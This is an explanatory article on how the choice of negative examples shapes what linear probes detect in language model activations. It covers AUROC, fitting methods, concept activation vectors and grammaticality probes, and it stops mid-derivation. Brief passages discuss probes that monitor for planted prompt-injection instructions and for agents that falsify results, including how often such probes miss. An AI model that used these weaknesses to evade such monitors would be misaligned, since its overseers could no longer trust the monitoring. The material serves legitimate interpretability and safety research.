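# How the choice of negative examples shapes what linear probes detect in model activations

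## What a linear probe is and where its negative examples come from

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, most often a language model, to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input. The property might be the grammaticality of a sentence, the truth of a statement, or the presence of an instruction an attacker has hidden in an email. Researchers train the probe on positive examples, which have the property, and negative examples, which are labeled as lacking it. The probe learns whatever separates the two sets, so the same positive examples can produce quite different detectors when paired with different negative examples.

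In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) noted that researchers had not yet looked closely at how the size and makeup of a probe's dataset affect its results. Most of the relevant experiments came later, many of them in 2026.

### From text to activations

A language model starts by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model). At the outset the vector encodes little more than which token stands there. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and every layer adds something to every vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

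$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward term comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

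An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. A 32-layer model computes 640 activations for a twenty-token text, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which ones to use.

The choice of position matters because attention in these models gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025), so the activation over the third word of a sentence contains no information about the tenth. Most probes therefore use the last token. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose a similar position based on an experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement and on a false one that differed by a single city name, copied individual activations from the true run into the false run, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from FALSE towards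 TRUE. One group of influential activations was over the statement's last word and the punctuation mark after it, and they took their probes' input from the punctuation mark, at layer 15. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

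The alternative is to average the activations over all tokens. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tried both readings at every layer to detect arithmetic errors they had planted in a model's context. The last-token reading performed exactly at chance before the first layer, so anything it detected later had to come from the model's computation. The same can't be concluded from an averaged reading, because it includes the altered number from the start. But a last-token reading can miss things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes for whether a prompt looks like a test or like real use. In one of six models, Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe was near chance at all but the first few layers, and the study also reports an averaged reading for that model.

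### Fitting and testing the classifier

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, followed the usual recipe. They took 50,000 sentences from two text collections, the Penn Treebank and Project Gutenberg, and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few tokens. They ran all the sentences through a language model and recorded the activation at the last token. That gave them a pile of vectors $h$, each with a label: 1 for intact, 0 for damaged. Logistic regression then looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring

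$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

as close as possible to the labels, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity inside the brackets is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, which is all that "linear" means here. Wang and colleagues repeated the fit for each layer and kept the one that did best on a fifth of the data that they had set aside.

A cruder method, called difference of means, skips the fitting and uses the average positive activation minus the average negative activation as the weights. Marks and Tegmark found that the resulting direction generalized to new datasets about as well as the one from logistic regression, at least in the larger models they tried.

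A probe has to be tested on texts it has not seen, but how much those texts differ from the training texts can vary. Marks and Tegmark held back a random 20% when testing on the dataset they had trained on, and also tried the probe on datasets with other topics and sentence forms. Goel and colleagues added a check that held back entire arithmetic problems, so that no near-copy of a training text could appear in the test. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained on twenty-nine of thirty forms of logical argument and tested on the remaining one. These methods guard against memorisation, but not against a flaw that the training and test texts share. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) make this point about probes for planted instructions in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. If the positives always come at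 certain points in a conversation, the held-out positives do too.

### Ranking well and deciding well

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a plain meaning: draw one positive and one negative at random, and AUROC is the chance that the positive gets the higher score. Wang and colleagues compute it by going through every such pair,

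$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{s \in P}\sum_{s' \in N}\left(\mathbb{1}[f(s) > f(s')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[f(s) = f(s')]\right)$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the sets of positives and negatives, $n_+$ and $n_-$ their sizes, and $f$ the probe's score. Each pair counts 1 if the order is right, one half if there is a tie and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The negatives are in the formula, so the number belongs to a probe *and* a set of negatives; swap the set and the AUROC can move although nobody has touched the probe.

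AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for research but can mislead anyone who wants to use the probe as an alarm. Suppose two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.8, and two negative examples score 0.7 and 0.6. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0 because both positives score higher than both negatives, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would flag all four examples, and half of those flags would be false positives.

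In real models, a score can rank examples well even when its threshold misclassifies many of them. Villuri and colleagues asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model always answered YES, which was correct for half of them. Yet the gap between its internal scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%. This score was the model's own output, but the arithmetic is the same for a probe. Kale and Vishwanath compared conversations containing a planted instruction with the same conversations without it. Across six models, in applications that the probes had seen in training, the standard probe had a median AUROC of 0.87 on this comparison. At a threshold of 0.5, it also flagged a median of 80% of the conversations without the instruction.

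A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more positive cases, and it can miss many even when AUROC is close to 1. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, sensibly report both AUROC and the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

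### One answer and three ways to spoil it

The table shows a correct, fitting answer to the question "How long does Mercury take to circle the Sun?" alongside three possible negatives.

| Text after the question | Role | Grammatical | True | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury circles the Sun in 88 days. | positive | yes | yes | yes |
| Days the in Mercury 88 circles Sun. | corrupted negative | no | makes no clear claim | no |
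| Mercury circles the Sun in 225 days. | altered negative | yes | no | yes, but wrongly |
| Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. | irrelevant negative | yes | yes | no |

A *corrupted negative* is text damaged without regard to its meaning, by inserting, deleting, shuffling or adding noise to tokens. An *altered negative* is fluent text with one meaningful element changed, such as a name, a number, a negation or a step of reasoning. An *irrelevant negative* is intact text that belongs to another prompt.

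Papers use these names inconsistently. Villuri and colleagues describe their invalid conclusions as "corrupted by a single semantic edit", and Goel and colleagues use the term corrupted context for a fluent calculation in which they make one value wrong and carry the consequences through the later steps. Both are altered negatives in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues use "perturbed" for sentences that are actually damaged. So it is worth checking what each paper did to its texts before comparing their probes.

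Suppose someone collects thousands of such questions and trains three probes on the same positives, each against a different kind of negative. Each probe might score close to 1.0 on held-out examples of its own kind and could pass for a detector of good answers. The table lists candidates for what each probe learned to detect, but in some rows several columns change together, and the table leaves out differences such as length, vocabulary and the probability the model assigns to the text. What each probe detects depends on how the negatives enter the fitted weights. No published study appears to have trained probes on one set of positives against each of the three kinds of negative, so the evidence comes from separate experiments on different models and texts.

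A *matched negative* shares everything with its positive except the property that the probe is meant to detect. Which text qualifies depends on that property. For a probe of truth, "in 225 days" comes close, though 225 may also be a less expected number than 88. For a probe of relevance, the sentence about boiling water is a poor match because it also differs from the positive in topic and wording. "Venus circles the Sun in 225 days" would be much better because it is true and has the same form as the positive but answers a different question.

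Villuri and colleagues built a task on this kind of swap. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. Each false claim uses the true end point of another ant's path, so the true and false claims contain the same positions overall. A probe given only the claim scored 0.500. Like irrelevant negatives, these negatives come from other prompts, but they are also matched.

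Researchers can also collect negatives instead of making them. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, a 2026 study, trains its probe on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, with linguists' judgements as labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim used ordinary email, which is plentiful, as negatives, and trained probes on 1,750 legitimate messages and as few as one to ten spam messages. Compared with training on equal numbers of each, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for their five best probes. On text-message spam, a kind of text absent from training, the gain was only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell slightly.

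### Three claims behind a high score

A high AUROC on held-out texts directly supports only the claim that some weighted sum of the activations distinguishes these positives from these negatives. Discussions of probes often go on to infer that the intended property distinguishes them, and that the model uses that property when it produces its output. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, warns against both inferences. A probe may reach its accuracy through other cues, and a model may encode information that plays no part in its behaviour.

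Testing whether a model uses the information a probe detects requires intervening on the model's activations. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave Gemma 2-2B-it fifty questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and fifty about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But when the team added the difference-of-means direction to the activations, the model declined fewer questions and made up more answers. Marks and Tegmark succeeded in pushing LLaMA-2-13B towards labelling false statements as true, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how they fitted the probe. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one, the difference-of-means direction from their city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction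 from the same statements scored 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. A failed intervention along one direction also does not prove that the model ignores the information, since many directions can separate the same two sets.

Whether a probe separates positives from negatives by the intended property depends on the choice of negatives. Any other property that also separates them is a *shortcut*. Kale and Vishwanath looked for shortcuts with a classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, not activations. It did nearly as well as the probes on the standard test. Such a *text-only baseline* shows that a shortcut is available, but not how far a given probe relies on it. Testing that requires changing the negatives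 so that they share the shortcut with the positives, because the probe can then no longer use it to tell them apart.

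## How the negatives enter the fitted direction

A property that positives and negatives share tends to drop out of what a probe learns, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose someone knew exactly how common every activation $h$ is among the positives, $p(h \mid +)$, and among the negatives, $p(h \mid -)$. The best score they could give $h$ is the logarithm of the odds that it came from a positive example. By Bayes' rule, that is

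$$\log\frac{P(+\mid h)}{P(-\mid h)} = \log p(h\mid +) - \log p(h\mid -) - \log \nu$$

where $\nu$ is the number of negatives per positive. Changing $\nu$ shifts every score by the same amount, which moves the threshold and leaves the ranking alone. Changing the kind of negative is more serious, because $p(h \mid -)$ affects different activations differently. New negatives therefore mean a new target.

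*Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives this formula for noise-contrastive estimation, a method that learns the distribution of some data by training a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise. The dependence on negatives is harmless there because the user chooses the noise and has a formula for its distribution. The user can put a model of the data into the ratio and adjust that model until the classifier is optimal, at which point the model matches the data (*The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, 2022). Nobody has a formula for how the activations of damaged sentences are distributed, so someone who trains a probe on them can't divide their distribution out of the ratio.

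Suppose $h$ has two parts, $u$ and $v$, that vary independently within each set. If $v$ has the same distribution in both sets, its log-probability is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels and the score depends on $u$ alone. When $u$ and $v$ vary together, $v$ can remain in the score even if its distribution is the same in both sets.

### From the ratio to a set of weights

A linear probe has only a weighted sum to work with, so it can't reproduce every such ratio. In one standard case it can. Suppose that the positive and negative activations form two bell-shaped clouds with different centres, $m_+$ and $m_-$, and the same spread. A matrix $S$, the within-class covariance, describes that spread: its diagonal holds the variance of each entry around its class mean, and the other cells record how strongly pairs of entries vary together. The log-density of each cloud is then

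$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-m)^\top S^{-1}(h-m)$$

plus a constant. Subtracting one cloud's expression from the other's removes the term that is quadratic in $h$, and what remains is a weighted sum with weights

$$w = S^{-1}(m_+ - m_-)$$

This is the linear discriminant. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two means.

The negatives enter this formula through their mean and their contribution to the spread $S$. If the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every entry, $S$ changes only the length of $w$, so the probe points along the difference of means.

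The difference of means is uncertain when the number of examples is limited. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, calculate that it equals $m_+ - m_-$ on average and varies around that value with covariance $\Sigma_+/n_+ + \Sigma_-/n_-$, where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances of the two sets. Adding negatives shrinks only the second term. With as few spam messages as Tyagi and Heimersheim used, nearly all the uncertainty in a difference-of-means direction would come from the spam, which may partly explain why their extra negatives helped only modestly.

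Schnoor and colleagues also show that ridge regression, a least-squares fit to the labels with a penalty on large weights, approaches the same direction when the penalty is strong and the two sets are the same size. With a strong penalty, then, the fitting method matters less, but the choice of negatives matters just as much.

### A worked example with two features

Imagine that a model computes only two numbers for each text: $R$, which is around 1 for a text that is relevant to its prompt and around 0 otherwise, and $I$, which is around 1 for an intact text and around 0 for a damaged one. The positives are relevant and intact, with mean $(1,1)$. Corrupted negatives keep their relevance and lose their intactness, with mean $(1,0)$, and irrelevant negatives have mean $(0,1)$. (Shuffling the words of a real answer would probably lower $R$ as well. The example keeps the features apart to make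 the arithmetic visible.)

With equal, uncorrelated noise in both features, the weights are easy to find. Against corrupted negatives they are $(1,1)-(1,0)=(0,1)$, so the score is simply $I$, and the threshold is 0.5. Against irrelevant negatives they are $(1,0)$, and the score is $R$. An even mixture of both kinds has mean $(0.5,0.5)$, which gives the direction $(1,1)$, a score of $R+I$ and a threshold of 1.5. A crossed test then shows each probe all four combinations, including the one that none of them met in training:

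| Text | $(R, I)$ | Trained against corrupted negatives | Trained against irrelevant negatives | Trained against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, intact | (1,1) | 1, accepts | 1, accepts | 2, accepts |
| Relevant, damaged | (1,0) | 0, rejects | 1, accepts | 1, rejects |
| Irrelevant, intact | (0,1) | 1, accepts | 0, rejects | 1, rejects |
| Irrelevant, damaged | (0,0) | 0, rejects | 0, rejects | 0, rejects |

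With little noise, all three probes would pass an ordinary held-out test. But the probe trained against corrupted negatives accepts the sentence about boiling water as an answer to a question about Mercury. Its AUROC for separating relevant from irrelevant text is exactly 0.5, because both have the same distribution of $I$. The probe trained against irrelevant negatives accepts word salad as long as the words concern Mercury. Only the probe trained against the mixture requires both properties.

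Even that probe detects good answers only in a limited sense. Suppose the model also computes a third number, representing truth, that has the same distribution in the positives and in both kinds of negative. If the noise is uncorrelated, all three probes give this number a weight of zero, so they all classify the fluent but false answer "in 225 days" as good.

### Proportions within a mixture

The even split in the mixture was chosen for convenience. Suppose instead that 90% of the negatives are corrupted and 10% are irrelevant, which could easily happen if damaged text is easier to produce. The mean of the negatives moves to $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the difference of means becomes $(0.1, 0.9)$. Positives now score 1.0, corrupted texts 0.1 and irrelevant texts 0.9. The midpoint between the class means scores 0.59, so a probe with its threshold there classifies irrelevant text as positive, even though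 the training set contained correctly labelled examples of it.

Accuracy and AUROC barely reflect the failure. If each feature has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the test set has as many positives as negatives, with the negatives in the same 90-to-10 mixture, accuracy is about 95% and AUROC about 0.98. Yet the probe classifies more than 99% of irrelevant texts as positive. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would reject about 71% of those texts, but also about 29% of the positives.

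The log-ratio itself is much less sensitive to proportions. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of kind $k$ among the negatives, and $s_k(h)$ the ideal score against that kind alone, with equal numbers on each side. The ideal score against the mixture is

$$s(h) = -\log \sum_k \pi_k\, e^{-s_k(h)}$$

if positives and negatives are equally numerous overall. The smallest $s_k$ contributes the largest exponential, so the total stays close to the lowest of the separate scores, and an activation needs to look better than every kind of negative to score well. The shares enter only through their logarithms. In the example with 10% irrelevant negatives, the ideal classifier rejects a clearly intact text when $R$ is below about 0.48, compared with 0.49 for an even split. Its boundary is bent, however, and a linear probe can only approximate it with a straight line.

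How well a probe learns from mixed negatives depends on the fitting method. The difference of means uses only the average of the negatives, so a rare kind has little influence. The full discriminant does better because the two kinds of negatives form separate clusters, and the distance between them counts as spread within the class. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ therefore shrinks the component of the weights along the line joining the clusters. With the same noise and the same 90-to-10 mixture, the discriminant's weights are in the ratio 46 to 54, close to $(1,1)$, and it rejects nearly all the irrelevant text.

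Logistic regression can avoid the problem in another way. Each example adds to its loss, and an irrelevant text that scores far above the threshold adds a lot, even if there are few texts like it. If a straight line can separate the positives from all the negatives, the total loss approaches zero only when every example is on the correct side. Without a penalty on large weights, the fit then moves towards the line with the widest margin, which in this example has direction $(1,1)$ for any proportions. But a strong penalty pulls the weights back towards the difference of means, and if the clouds overlap a lot, the proportions affect the direction again. It is therefore hard to predict from the formula alone how much adding a small share of a missing kind of negative would help a real probe.

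### Why weights can point away from the class difference

So far the noise in the two features has been uncorrelated. Now suppose that something else about a text, perhaps its length, raises or lowers both readings together. Give each feature a variance of 1 and the pair a correlation of 0.6, and train only against corrupted negatives:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}-0.94\\ 1.56\end{pmatrix}$$

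The weight on relevance is negative, even though positives and corrupted negatives are equally relevant. Every training text is relevant, so an unusually high $R$ suggests that the shared noise has raised both readings, and subtracting some of $R$ gives a less noisy estimate of $I$. This improves the probe on its training task. Its AUROC against corrupted negatives is 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the difference-of-means direction under the same noise.

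The correction causes errors outside the training task. Irrelevant text has a low $R$ for reasons unrelated to noise, but the probe still raises its score to compensate. A typical irrelevant text scores 1.56, while a typical positive scores 0.63. The probe's AUROC for ranking relevant text above irrelevant text is about 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even text that is both irrelevant and damaged scores 0, which is above the threshold of −0.16, so the probe classifies it as positive. Matching the average relevance of positives and negatives did not make the probe's score independent of relevance.

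Researchers who study brain recordings ran into this problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguished a classifier's weights from its activation pattern, which describes how the measurements change with the signal. A later study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives an extreme case. One measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and another is just the noise. The best prediction adds the two with equal weights, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the quantity. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. In the two-feature example, this turns $(-0.94, 1.56)$ back into the direction $(0,1)$, the difference between the class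 means.

In language models, probe weights differ greatly from class differences. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks. They copied single activations from the reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. Activations that led to the right answer were positives, and the rest were negatives. They trained a probe for each task at three layers of each model, 150 in all. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

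The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99. The 0.99 is almost guaranteed mathematically (it would be exactly 1 for the linear discriminant), so the low cosines are the real finding, though they are still well above those expected for two random directions in thousands of dimensions. The weights also varied more with the training questions than the difference of means did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar results. The median cosine between those two was 0.82 for LLaMA's weights and 0.84 for Qwen's, against 0.99 for the difference of means.

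So there are two reasonable answers to which direction a probe has found, and they serve different purposes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared them in image classifiers. They altered images in controlled ways, for instance by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, and found the true direction by comparing each image's activations with and without the change. On three datasets, at every convolutional layer of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were. The classifier's weights separated the images better, which is what its fitting optimises. This may also help explain why the difference-of-means direction worked so much better in Marks and Tegmark's interventions.

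Individual weights can also mislead because they depend on the scale of the activations. Pahde and colleagues prove that if one entry of the activations becomes a thousand times larger, unpenalised logistic regression gives a weight for that entry that is a thousand times smaller, and every prediction stays the same. A large weight on a raw activation can therefore simply mean that the entry has small values. Mehrafarin and Konstas rescaled every entry before fitting so that the penalty applied equally to all of them.

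Using class means removes the tilt that correlated noise causes, but it doesn't correct for badly chosen negatives. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise leaves the difference of means unchanged on average if the noise is independent of the label, but a shortcut is not. If the negatives are consistently shorter than the positives and the activations encode length, the difference of means contains length too, and collecting more examples of the same sort only makes the estimate of that mixture more precise.

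### Concept activation vectors and their counterexamples

Researchers working on image models had already made the choice of negatives an explicit part of their method. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the *concept activation vector* in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get one for stripes, they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, train a linear probe to tell the two apart, and use its weights as the vector. They then measure how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra".

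Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They keep a concept only if its effect on the class is consistent across the runs. This protects against an unlucky draw of counterexamples but can't reveal a bias that all the draws share, for example if the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are mostly landscapes.

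For finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues change the kind of negatives they use. A *relative* concept activation vector for stripes uses dotted and meshed textures as negatives instead of random pictures. The positives are the same, but anything that distinguishes textures in general from other pictures now occurs in both the positives and the negatives, so the vector measures whether an image is closer to stripes than to the other two patterns. In terms of the worked example, this moves the negatives' mean so that the difference between the means contains less besides stripes.

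*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) shows that the direction can depend on the negatives even when the positives are fixed. Walker trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and built vectors towards the digit 0, each starting from a different digit. With his own method, which uses pairs of activations near the boundary between two digits, the vectors from 7 to 0 and from 9 to 0 were similar, but the one from 6 to 0 pointed in a different direction. Vectors from ordinary linear classifiers varied less, so the size of the effect depends on the fitting method. It may also differ in language models, which are very different from a small digit network.

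Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of counterexamples "rather arbitrary" and consider it a weakness that earlier work had largely overlooked. To test the worst case, they attacked the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier. By manipulating the concept vector, they could shift the measured influence of a concept on chosen image classes towards the result they wanted. They leave open how robust the method is under ordinary conditions.

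One proposed remedy is to use no negatives. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a study of abusive-language classifiers in which the researchers averaged only the positives' activations, to lessen the influence of randomly chosen counterexamples. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the average of the positives is also their difference from the zero vector. The zero vector in effect becomes the negative, and the direction keeps everything the positives have in common, including whatever they share with all other text. If the average of the whole dataset is subtracted instead, the direction still depends on the negatives, because the dataset includes them. Schnoor and colleagues show that this gives exactly the same direction as the difference between the positive and negative means.

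### The same choice in activation patching

Marks and Tegmark chose a token position using activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another. What patching reveals also depends on the comparison prompt, even when the original prompt stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Copying from the Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows where it selects which fact about the landmark to recall.

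Patching between two prompts misses components that respond only to what the prompts share. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect only that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, the fitted direction puts zero weight on a shared feature in the example with uncorrelated noise.

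Unlike probing, patching intervenes on the model, but it still tests only the contrast between the chosen prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what a component tracks, and varying everything the explanation covers for confirming that a proposed set of components accounts for a whole behaviour. Choosing a probe's negatives involves a similar trade-off. Changing one property at a time makes a result easier to interpret, but a probe trained that way has not been trained to reject anything else.

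## Corrupted negatives: does the probe read damage, improbability or grammar?

Damaging text is the easiest way to make negatives, and researchers were doing it well before today's language models. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) introduced a set of tests for sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. One test, bigram shift, uses ordinary sentences as positives and, as negatives, sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, such as "What you are doing out there?"

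Swapping words within a sentence doesn't change which words it contains or how long it is, so a classifier can't detect the swap from word counts or length. But the swapped sentence has still been edited, contains an unusual sequence of words, and breaks a rule of English. A classifier could use any of these differences to tell it from an intact sentence, and the same ambiguity affects every probe trained on damaged text.

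One way to start separating these possibilities is to hold the amount of editing fixed. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) describes swapping two adjacent words, either within a phrase or across a phrase boundary. Both swaps move two words by one place, so if a model's representations depended only on the amount of editing, they should shift equally. The researchers expected a larger shift when more phrase boundaries lay between the two words and, as the title indicates, they found traces of phrase structure in the representations.

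### Training on random damage

Wang and colleagues made their negatives by inserting one to five random words into a sentence, deleting one to five words, or shuffling a window of five tokens, in roughly equal proportions. Shuffling turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?" Some random edits leave a sentence grammatical, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 of the damaged sentences, and it rejected 93.72% of them. If Claude's judgements are right, about one negative in sixteen has the wrong label. The paper reports that Claude accepted exactly the same percentage of undamaged sentences, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

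The damage also creates shortcuts for the probe. Wang and colleagues drew the inserted words uniformly from a list of distinct words, so rare words such as "Democratization" appear far more often than in normal text. An insertion can also fall at the end of the sentence, which should happen in about one in seven insertion negatives for a 20-token sentence. A probe that reads the last token would then get a random word instead of the usual full stop. Length is probably less of a problem because insertions and deletions shift the average in opposite directions.

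A high score on held-out damaged sentences could therefore come partly from these giveaways. The more informative tests use sentences that linguists wrote or collected. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA has about 10,700 separate sentences, 70% of them acceptable, and SyntaxGym has about 2,400 sentences built around particular constructions. Wang and colleagues trained a probe for each of six base models (models trained to predict text but not to chat) with one to nine billion parameters. They compared each probe with string probability, measured as the average log-probability that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens.

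| Test | String probability | Probe trained on random damage |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, AUROC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| BLiMP, share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| CoLA, AUROC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUROC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The ranges cover the 95% confidence intervals of all six models. The probe is clearly better on all these measures, except that for OLMo-3-7B the two methods' intervals overlap on SyntaxGym and meet at 0.80 for the share of BLiMP pairs ranked correctly. The probe has learned something that also occurs in sentences nobody has shuffled or cut, but it is still a mediocre detector of grammatical errors.

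The probe's scores varied by type of error, which gives a clue to what it learned. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.97 on BLiMP's determiner-noun agreement pairs ("these dog") and between 0.85 and 0.92 on wrongly used irregular verb forms. It did much worse on ellipsis (0.63 to 0.69), quantifiers (0.63 to 0.70) and island effects, which are limits on where a question word can come from in a sentence (0.63 to 0.73). None of the three edits changes the form of a word, but they do put words beside unsuitable neighbours, which is similar to an agreement error. Islands and ellipsis depend more on the structure of the whole sentence. One plausible reading is that the probe mostly detects local misfits between words, which include more than the three edits produce but do not cover all of grammar. String probability ranked 82 to 89% of the ellipsis pairs correctly, compared with 71 to 78% for the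 probe.

Wang and colleagues also ran the crossed test in reverse, training probes on BLiMP and testing them on the randomly damaged sentences. The AUROC was 0.97 or 0.98 for every model, whereas probes trained on random damage were only moderately good at recognising BLiMP's subtler violations. Part of the difference is probably that a sentence with several random words breaks several rules at once, which makes it easier to spot.

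### Other languages and implausible sentences

The probe trained on English also worked to some extent in languages where it could not rely on familiar English words. For Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the six models, its AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.70 in Japanese and 0.65 in Russian, while string probability scored 0.66, 0.59 and 0.47. The probe's gains over string probability were smaller in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.02 or less in Dutch, Italian and Chinese and zero in Japanese. String probability was better than the probe at ranking Dutch minimal pairs in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested on other languages, scoring 0.84 to the probe's 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 to 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B.

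Probes trained on a language other than English transferred poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B, their AUROC on other languages was between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest this may reflect the dominance of English in the model's training data. That may be right, but the probes' training sets differed in more than language. The English probe used randomly damaged sentences as negatives, whereas the other probes were trained on each language's own benchmark, with different negatives and, in most cases, far fewer sentences. Training probes with randomly damaged Swedish or Chinese sentences would show how much of the gap is due to language.

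The probe was weak on semantic plausibility. Wang and colleagues tested it on three sets of pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one describes a less likely event. String probability separated these pairs substantially better than the probe did. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the probe is selective for grammar, but the same result would be a failure if the probe were used to filter out bad answers. The training negatives were broken sentences, so training on them did little to teach the probe to distinguish sensible sentences from fluent nonsense, let alone from fluent factual errors.

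### Probability as a rival explanation

Random damage nearly always makes a sentence less probable, so a direction for string probability would also separate the damaged training sentences from the intact ones. Wang and colleagues could predict average log-probability moderately well from the last token's activation, explaining 51 to 68% of its variance. But the scores of the probe trained to detect damage followed log-probability only loosely. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put sentences in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA.

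String probability is a poor guide to grammar when the sentences being compared say different things. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this with a simple model of how sentences arise. A speaker has a message $m$ and usually expresses it correctly, but occasionally makes errors, each with a small probability $\epsilon$ that is spread over $K$ possible slips. If one message accounts for nearly all the probability of a sentence, their model gives approximately

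$$\log P(\text{correct sentence}) \approx \log P(m) + \log(1-\epsilon)$$

$$\log P(\text{sentence with } d \text{ errors}) \approx \log P(m) + \log(1-\epsilon) - d\log\frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

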